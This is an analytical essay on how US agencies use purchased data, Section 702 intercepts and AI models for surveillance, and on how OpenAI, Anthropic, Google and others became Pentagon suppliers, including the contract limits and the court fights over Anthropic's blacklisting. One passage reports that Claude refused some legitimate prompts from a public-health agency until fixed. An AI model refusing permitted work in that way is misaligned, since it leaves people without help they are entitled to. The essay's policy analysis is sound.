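The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution usually requires the government to get a warrant from a judge before it searches someone's private life. Courts long held that this protection did not cover records a person had given to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception and ruled that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended the rule to shorter periods, because even a brief record of someone's movements can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

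Agencies avoid both rulings by buying personal data, such as location or browsing records, from data brokers, often without a warrant. Data bought this way is called commercially available information. Faiza Patel explains in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the agencies read *Carpenter* as a limit only on forcing a company to produce records, so they consider themselves free to buy the same kind of record from a willing seller. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* notes that they need only a procurement contract.

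The purchases seem to be very large. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history. The Defense Department admits buying commercial data but has not revealed how much.

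Unlike a marketing company, the government can arrest or deport people, though officials can fairly point out that marketing companies and foreign spy services can buy the same records. The court was also worried about how much a location trail reveals, and it reveals just as much when the government buys it.

The rules on purchased data give the agencies that buy it a lot of discretion. Under a 2024 framework, intelligence agencies are supposed to give sensitive data extra protection, but Patel points out that the framework does not name location records as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information or reveals their "pattern of life". In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, but the Senate never took up the bill.

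### From scattered records to a profile

Agencies could combine these records before language models existed. Programs such as Gotham, made by the data company Palantir, joined entries from two datasets when they shared an identifier, such as a telephone number. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used another Palantir tool to link government databases with commercial ones.

Suppose a broker sells a phone's movements under a random number instead of a name. The phone is at one house at night and at a school on weekdays, so an analyst with property records and a staff list could work out that it belongs to a particular teacher. An older program could help with that once somebody had arranged the addresses in matching columns. A language model could also detect that an anonymous online post about a dispute at a school resembles the teacher's public writing, even though the post contains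 no identifier. Patel cites studies in which models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in a set of interviews from which researchers had removed the identifying details.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that a model could infer someone's membership of a mosque from their visits to its website, their engagement with its social media posts and their phone's location during services (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). He argued that many of the old protections against surveillance relied on the difficulty of carrying it out. Following one person took a great deal of work, and nobody could go back and record where that person had been the year before.

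An analyst can also start with a trait and ask for everyone who has it. Patel's examples are asking who is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement or organise an anti-abortion rally. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil-rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A modern programme with the same aim would need far fewer people.

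### Three million false alarms

Suppose an agency screens 300 million people to find 1,000 who are planning attacks. Its test flags 99 per cent of the attackers and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. The test catches 990 attackers and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 299,999,000 people, or 2,999,990. Only about one flagged person in 3,000 is an attacker.

Spending an hour on each flagged person would take 1,500 investigators a full year. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the false alarms to about 30,000 and still flag 980 of the attackers. But a second model that used the same purchased records would probably make many of the same mistakes.

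The same test does much better when the people it looks for are less rare:

| People screened | People the agency wants | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million residents | 1,000 attackers | 990 | 2,999,990 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 contacts of known suspects | 100 attackers | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 300 million residents | 10 million protesters | 9.9 million | 2.9 million | 77% |

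The second row shows that the arithmetic is a much weaker argument against using a model on the contacts of known suspects than against screening everybody. The third row is the most worrying, because a test that is useless for finding terrorists would work quite well for finding protesters, since there are so many of them. It would still make errors, but a government that wanted a list of its opponents could tolerate them.

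Better models would not easily improve the result in the first row. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 300,000. Patel cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 per cent, so an analyst cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to sort correct flags from wrong ones.

An agency could not investigate three million people, but it could, with little effort, put them on a list for extra questioning at the border. Patel also suggests that analysts may fear being blamed for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. Guariglia adds that officials short of time may approve whatever the system recommends.

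### Searching intercepted messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act raises a different problem because its data comes from interception. Goitein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that Congress passed it in 2008 to help the government deal with terrorism and other foreign threats. The law lets agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to an official estimate in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too.

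The FBI can then search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search, and EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* warns about combining AI with these searches and with data purchases. The FBI reported running 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022. The number had fallen to 7,413 in 2025, although that was higher than the year before.

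Language models could make those figures misleading. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a query as entering a search term or identifier. But an analyst could ask a model to summarise a batch of messages, and the summary might describe an American whose name nobody had typed. Restore The Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* argues that a prompt could avoid the logging and justification that a query requires. The campaign group was criticising Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon analyse bulk commercial data on Americans but was reportedly willing to let the NSA use its model on foreign-intelligence material. An agency could log prompts as easily as it logs searches, so whether prompts avoid those requirements depends largely on whether the law counts them as queries.

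The FBI has already tested the limits of what counts as a "query", without using a chatbot. FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before they run an ordinary query about an American, according to The American Prospect (2026). The surveillance court had objected to filtering tools that, according to Elizabeth Goitein, a colleague of Patel's at the Brennan Center, let staff choose from lists of people in contact with foreign targets. Goitein told the magazine that Congress should redefine "query" to prevent "creative interpretations by the FBI".

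Training a model on intercepted messages would cause more trouble than having it read them. Feldman (2026) points out in *The Collection Fallacy* that intelligence rules assume officials can tag, search and delete individual records, whereas a model turns its training data into statistical weights. An official can delete an American's message from a database that a model only reads, but if the model was trained on the message, deleting the original does not remove what the model learned. Patel (2026) likewise argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models weaken the rules meant to protect Americans.

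Defenders of Section 702 reply that a search collects nothing new. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that requiring a separate warrant for information the government had already collected would be a mistake, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). According to an article in Lawfare, an online journal about law and national security, searches can also identify the victims of foreign cyberattacks, who would presumably want to know. Adam Klein told senators that the programme gathers foreign intelligence at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible (*Prepared Statement of Adam I. Klein*, 2026).

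Baker's argument is stronger for a search that retrieves one message than for a model that reads thousands and describes the people in them, because much of the model's intrusion happens after collection. Courts have not settled whether even ordinary searches need a warrant. Another article in Lawfare notes that one ruling has required one and others have not.

### The law that expired

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 for the first time since Congress passed it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*. The surveillance continues because in March the court approved another year of it, until 17 March 2027.

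In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029. Its bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' data and created criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules, but it did not require a warrant. The House attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who also chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies began refusing to comply.

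Supporters hoped to renew the law before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. EFF and more than 25 other groups opposed this because legislators would get no separate vote on a warrant requirement. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. Delay probably helps the reformers, since Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

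The proposed warrant would protect only Americans. The agencies could still search for a British customer of an American email company without one.

### Would this have happened without the security turn?

Most of the growth in state surveillance would have happened without the shift from safety to security. US agencies were intercepting messages under Section 702 by 2008 and buying location data by 2020, and Palantir's software was joining records well before language models could. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the legal loopholes are older than AI but matter more because of it. In Britain, the intelligence agencies complained to a 2023 review by Lord Anderson that safeguards on bulk datasets got in the way of machine learning. In April 2024, ten months before ministers renamed AISI, Parliament loosened the rules for data in which people have little or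 no expectation of privacy.

The shift to AI security has given the state better tools for watching people and weaker internal rules. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The government considers it lawful to buy Americans' location records, so that phrase rules out little. However, Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* reports that OpenAI's contract bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The internal rules weakened in June, when Trump rescinded Biden's framework.

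A government with no interest in an AI race would probably have bought language models anyway, much as earlier governments bought Palantir's software. It might have bought them more slowly and kept Biden's rules, but the agencies would have had the same data and the same legal theory for using it.

On hacking, the same policy serves both security and privacy. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that they can use it to spy. Guariglia argues that AI makes this riskier, because flaws are now easier to find and somebody else will soon find the same one. He cites EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA built around one such flaw and that hostile attackers later used. He advises reporting flaws and getting them fixed, which would protect hospitals as well as people whom an agency might want to watch.

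### Checks in the name of AI safety

The newer checks collect information about people and companies that use AI or the chips it runs on. The first two in the table are American proposals, and the other two are OpenAI policies.

| Check | Information | Who gathers it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers (Commerce Department proposal, January 2024) | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet addresses | Cloud companies, which would also report large AI training runs to the department | Foreign customers |
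| Chip location (Chip Security Act, introduced May 2025) | Where a chip is | Exporters, which would report diverted chips to the department | Advanced chips under export control |
| Strong cyber tools (OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, February 2026) | Proof of identity | OpenAI | People who want fewer restrictions on security work |
| Reports to police (OpenAI policy, August 2025) | Conversations that software flags and employees review | OpenAI, which may pass them on | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |

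The cloud rule's identity checks date from January 2021, when Trump ordered them at the end of his first term because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reports on training runs. The rule is limited to foreigners, but in practice a provider has to ask all its customers for some information to find out which of them are foreign.

Checking a chip's location need not reveal much about its use. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described one method in a 2024 report. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That may be enough to show that the chip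 is not in China, but it doesn't show who is using it or for what. Chinese regulators still summoned the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors, which the company denied having. A government that could require this feature could later require one that switches chips off remotely.

Identity checks for cyber tools affect fewer people but can expose more about each of them. A security researcher who shows OpenAI a passport links their real name to a record of the weaknesses they have been studying, and a court could order the company to hand over that record. Some researchers work under pseudonyms because companies have threatened to sue people who report flaws. These researchers may have to give up their anonymity to use the better tool.

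Reports to the police come closest to what civil-liberties groups usually mean by surveillance, because they begin with a company scanning private conversations. Here too, a low error rate can still produce many false alarms. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a system that wrongly flagged one in a million of them each week would flag 800 innocent people. Employees review the flags before OpenAI contacts anyone, and the company said in 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police.

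Failing to report someone can also have terrible consequences. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous year and considered telling the police, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for reporting. It relaxed its criteria after the killings. Most people would probably support that change, but a private company, not a legislature, set both the old threshold and the new one. The reporting policy also had little to do with national security, since OpenAI had originally announced it in a post about helping users in distress.

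### Who should be allowed to have powerful AI?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restricting access to AI as a general strategy. They call this strategy nonproliferation, the term for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors had proposed nonproliferation for AI a month earlier in "Superintelligence Strategy".

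Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so a restriction would need extraordinary international coordination to last. It would also leave a few companies in control of the technology, so a failure at any one of them could affect everybody. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the defences an attacker must get past. For instance, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, whereas a model often has no way to detect that a polite email it is asked to write will be used for fraud.

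Their argument matters for privacy because a government determined to control who has a model would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. A model can fit on a portable drive, which makes it easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Guariglia reaches a similar position starting from civil liberties, and wants companies to be free to release models without asking the government's permission.

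Resilience is less convincing against an engineered virus, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. It can also involve checks, since companies that sell synthetic DNA often screen both orders and customers. This screening is one of the more sensible defences against a biological attack.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, dispute the assumption that the most dangerous systems are those trained with the most computing power. The reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order, for instance, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A rule based on computing power would miss the models the Ukrainian military uses, which are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia chip. It would also miss a dataset that someone has assembled for training software to pick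 out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

These examples show that such rules are incomplete, but they don't show that the rules are useless. Biden's threshold was aimed at general models that might help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and a program that recognises ships can't help with either. Gupta and Reddie are more persuasive about whom the rules disadvantage or fail to protect. Large companies can afford to comply and gain influence over what regulators measure, while small laboratories often can't. People in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America face imported surveillance tools that don't use language models and so fall outside the controls. *Mind the Gap* (2024) similarly pointed out that people who worry about models spreading knowledge of chemical and biological weapons had not given the same attention to the personal data in those models.

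### Can the checks stay narrow?

Supporters of customer checks reply that the checks need to cover very few people. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies verify only customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so about 8,000 of them would have to run for a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nobody rents that many chips by accident or as a hobby, and a company that does rent them has little claim to anonymity.

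A check this narrow would miss the small systems that worry Gupta and Reddie. Officials could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but would then have to identify many more customers, including students and ordinary businesses. Gupta and Reddie would rather test what systems can do. That also seems better for privacy, because the tester examines a model instead of keeping files on its users.

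Supporters often model AI rules on banks, which have checked their customers' identities for decades. American banks and other financial firms now send the government more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, most of them about people who will never be charged with a crime. An AI rule could avoid some of this if it barred officials from using customer records for other purposes and made companies delete them by a fixed date. The Commerce Department's proposal would instead have required cloud companies to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed.

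## How did frontier laboratories become military suppliers, and did their limits hold?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta still banned military uses of their models, and Google had publicly pledged not to build weapons. All three had dropped those rules by February 2025. That July, the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic kept two limits on military use of its model, Claude, and in early 2026 the government blacklisted the company.

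### From bans to contracts

OpenAI was the first to relax its limits. Its terms explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The new terms still prohibited customers from developing weapons or harming people, but no longer excluded the armed forces as customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic* reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon was already using the company's models under the old ban through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and applied its own policies.

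Meta followed on 4 November 2024. The licence for its Llama models, which are free to download, had barred military use, but Meta now made an exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older version of Llama for military purposes, so the ban was mostly restraining users who chose to comply with it.

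In June 2024 Anthropic changed its usage policy to let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though it still barred them from using it to design weapons or hack maliciously. On 7 November it announced that Palantir would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon's cloud. On 4 December OpenAI announced a partnership with the drone maker Anduril to improve systems that defend against hostile drones. The companies published no price for either deal. Fortune (2024) reported in November that most of the military's work with generative AI still seemed to be small projects and tests.

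In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify people and objects in drone footage. That year the company promised not to build technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed the promise on 4 February 2025. Even while in force, the pledge allowed a lot of defence business. In 2022 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle won a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to the Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

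The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four laboratory agreements on 14 July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Actual spending started far lower. When Poulson checked the procurement records in 2026 for *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million. Cyber Command, which carries out the military's hacking operations, had paid the company more, $3.5 million, for training on its products.

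### What the contract records contain

The texts of these agreements stayed secret until The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and later amendments, including one that put OpenAI's models on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent amendments when it published its findings on 8 September 2026.

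The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test data, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. In return, the companies would describe how their models were likely to develop, comment on the department's AI strategy, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google was to teach seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

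Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Some of this closeness is normal, since a company has to learn about military logistics to build a useful logistics tool. The clauses on strategy are harder to defend, because a company that advises the Pentagon on how to adopt AI has an obvious interest in what it recommends.

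The clause on "risk forecasting" has the same problem. Under it, the laboratories were to predict dangers that their next models might bring, so that the department could avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, objected that this lets companies judge the risks of their own products. She said that their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and had favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or human extinction. The Pentagon needs to hear from the people who build the models, because they see them first, but it could also pay somebody independent to check what they say.

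All four companies agreed to language about refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Goodfriend thinks this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the term "autonomous systems" can include supply trucks and unarmed reconnaissance drones. Anthropic also said it objected to using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare before the model was reliable enough, and it offered to help the Pentagon with reliability research.

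An amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside combatant commands, the military headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. It includes a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but they don't include the companies' agreements for classified networks, where one would be most likely to appear.

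The most disputed document describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which would be designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the document was an early draft. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. But on 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a paper agreeing to a document with the same version number as the disputed one. Neither has released the text they say is the real one.

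The records show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The Pentagon may have wanted it for legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An intelligence analyst who asks about nerve agents would have the same trouble. Khlaaf's more worrying reading, that the phrase means few safeguards or none, is also fair, because the phrase doesn't specify which requests the model should stop refusing.

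### Was it China, principle or money?

Critics say that the companies and their allies talked up rivalry with China, and that the government responded with contracts and lighter regulation. In the most detailed version of this argument, Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub argue that technology companies present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as its only possible suppliers. They say this has encouraged the Pentagon to take shortcuts in buying and testing. Khlaaf and her AI Now colleague Sarah Myers West also blame talk of extinction.

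Toh and Ayoub have good evidence of influence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021. In 2025 the army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The army says they will have no role in its contracts with companies, but advice to use more AI could still help their employers.

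The report's evidence on regulation concerns procurement. A 1962 law, TINA, requires a contractor to certify its costs when the government has no competing price to compare. Without those figures, a sole supplier can charge almost any price. Congress has raised the contract value that triggers this requirement from $100,000 to $10 million, a hundredfold increase, while American prices rose about tenfold. It also exempted companies that don't normally do business with the military. Officials now defend further cuts to these rules as a way to keep up in an AI arms race.

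That shows how officials justify deregulation, but much of it happened before anyone worried about chatbots. Toh and Ayoub also list President Trump's relaxation of export controls on advanced AI chips among the industry's gains. A government that put competition with China first would have been unlikely to relax them, so the industry's commercial interests probably explain more than fear of China does. Talk of extinction explains even less, since the administration that signed the 2025 agreements had openly scorned AI safety.

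The companies say they work with the military because democracies should lead in AI. Google's executives gave this reason when they dropped the weapons pledge, and Meta gave a similar one for opening Llama to security agencies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies. This is a respectable reason to sell to the American military, but a much weaker one for dropping every limit on the sale, because a democracy can also misuse AI, as Amodei himself argues.

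Revenue is the simpler explanation, though the early sums were small. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so $2 million would hardly have interested them. The attraction was the prospect of larger sums later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked in one fiscal year for work with nine AI companies. That figure overstates what laboratories earned, because the nine include companies that merely own a large stake in a recipient. Palantir and Anduril each took in a little over $900 million from defence in the 2025 fiscal year, and Anduril's defence revenue had typically more than doubled each year. A laboratory could reasonably hope for similar growth.

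Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is the best test of these explanations. A company that cared only about revenue would have accepted the Pentagon's terms, unless it thought refusing would win it other customers. But Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions before it refused anything, which suggests it wanted the business quite badly.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a special version of Claude for national-security work since March 2025. It also gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this time, the usage policy for the department forbade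 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and no official called either restriction a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them. By January 2026 its policy for the department permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In 2024 Anthropic had still barred government customers from malicious hacking.

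Anthropic refused to give up the two remaining limits. On surveillance, Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the department's research chief, that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, such as assembling profiles from purchased data. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control and that a mistake could be very grave. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

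Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile made the demand general policy. On 9 January he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

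Lin later pointed out that those two threats were inconsistent. A supply-chain risk is a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage or exploit, whereas invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national defence.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made a formal determination on 3 March. The department notified Anthropic the next day, but Anthropic received the determination itself only on 19 March, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed with the appeals court in Washington.

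The ban didn't immediately stop the military from using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Claude was also reportedly used in the January operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Neither use necessarily broke Anthropic's rules, because a model that proposes targets for a person to approve is not conducting autonomous warfare. But Anthropic would have struggled to find out if either use had broken them. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had contributed to an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

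### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed" and said he agreed with Anthropic's position on misuse. OpenAI announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

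OpenAI published excerpts from the agreement on 28 February and revised wording on 2 March. The table compares both with the policy Anthropic applied to the Pentagon.

| Subject | Anthropic's policy by January 2026 | OpenAI's agreement of 27 February | OpenAI's revision of 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military and intelligence work, including offensive hacking | All lawful purposes | No change |
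| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information; existing law applies | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| High-stakes decisions | No separate limit known | No decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | No change |
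| Military intelligence agencies | Permitted | No separate exclusion | Not covered without a further agreement |
| Technical control | Restrictions trained into the model; no direct view of how the department uses it | OpenAI runs safeguards in the cloud, with cleared staff involved | No change |

OpenAI's original clause on surveillance added little to existing law, so agencies could still feed purchased location records to a model. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, admitted that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new forms of legal surveillance. The revision closes much of that gap. It is broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it covers the deliberate tracking of a single American as well as mass surveillance. The word "intentionally" weakens it, since a model that reads a large dataset for some other purpose can reveal a great deal about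 Americans.

The weapons clauses differ more. Anthropic's limit stays the same whatever the Pentagon decides, while OpenAI's depends partly on Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or OpenAI. Where OpenAI's clause forbids only what the Pentagon already forbids, it is useful mainly as a record of what the two sides understood when they signed.

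OpenAI argues that its technical arrangements matter more than the wording. Its models run in the cloud, and the company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This makes some uses harder, but a drone with a radio link doesn't need to carry the model. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that turns a commander's orders into instructions for drone swarms. Under one successful entry's plan, an OpenAI model would translate the spoken commands. The model would not choose targets in that system, so OpenAI could say that its limit was intact, but few people who had read only the announcement would have expected such a product.

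The companies also disagree with outside observers about who had more technical control. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the laboratories closely, reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) that the government version of Claude had monitoring software that could block requests, and that Anthropic's engineers could see what users asked. Lin's order contradicts him on both points, describing a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt but could not intervene, and whose scores Anthropic could not see. If the order is right, OpenAI may have the better means of noticing a breach, even though Anthropic had the stricter wording.

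OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services under the agreement. Poulson notes that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time. The NSA and Cyber Command have traditionally shared a single leader, so the contract might have affected how readers judged OpenAI's assurance.

Eight companies, including Google and Musk's SpaceX, signed classified-network deals in May 2026. Several said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports. One company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). The public has not seen the contracts, so it is hard to say whether these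 limits are stronger than OpenAI's. The Pentagon lost a supplier it liked when Anthropic refused, but it had eight others within about ten weeks.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. He made one under a statute on defence purchasing (10 U.S.C. § 3252), and Anthropic challenged that designation before Lin in California, along with Trump's order to all agencies. He made the other under a broader procurement statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713), and challenges to designations under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

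In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on a claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, and the government eventually conceded that the company couldn't.

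The department's behaviour also undermined its case. Right after the blacklisting, it told Anthropic "we are very close here" and kept negotiating. It was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model when Lin ruled. An appeal was likely, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's second designation as a supply chain risk, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block tasks the military considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. The majority thought them irrelevant because it read the statute as depending on what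 a supplier does, whatever its motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

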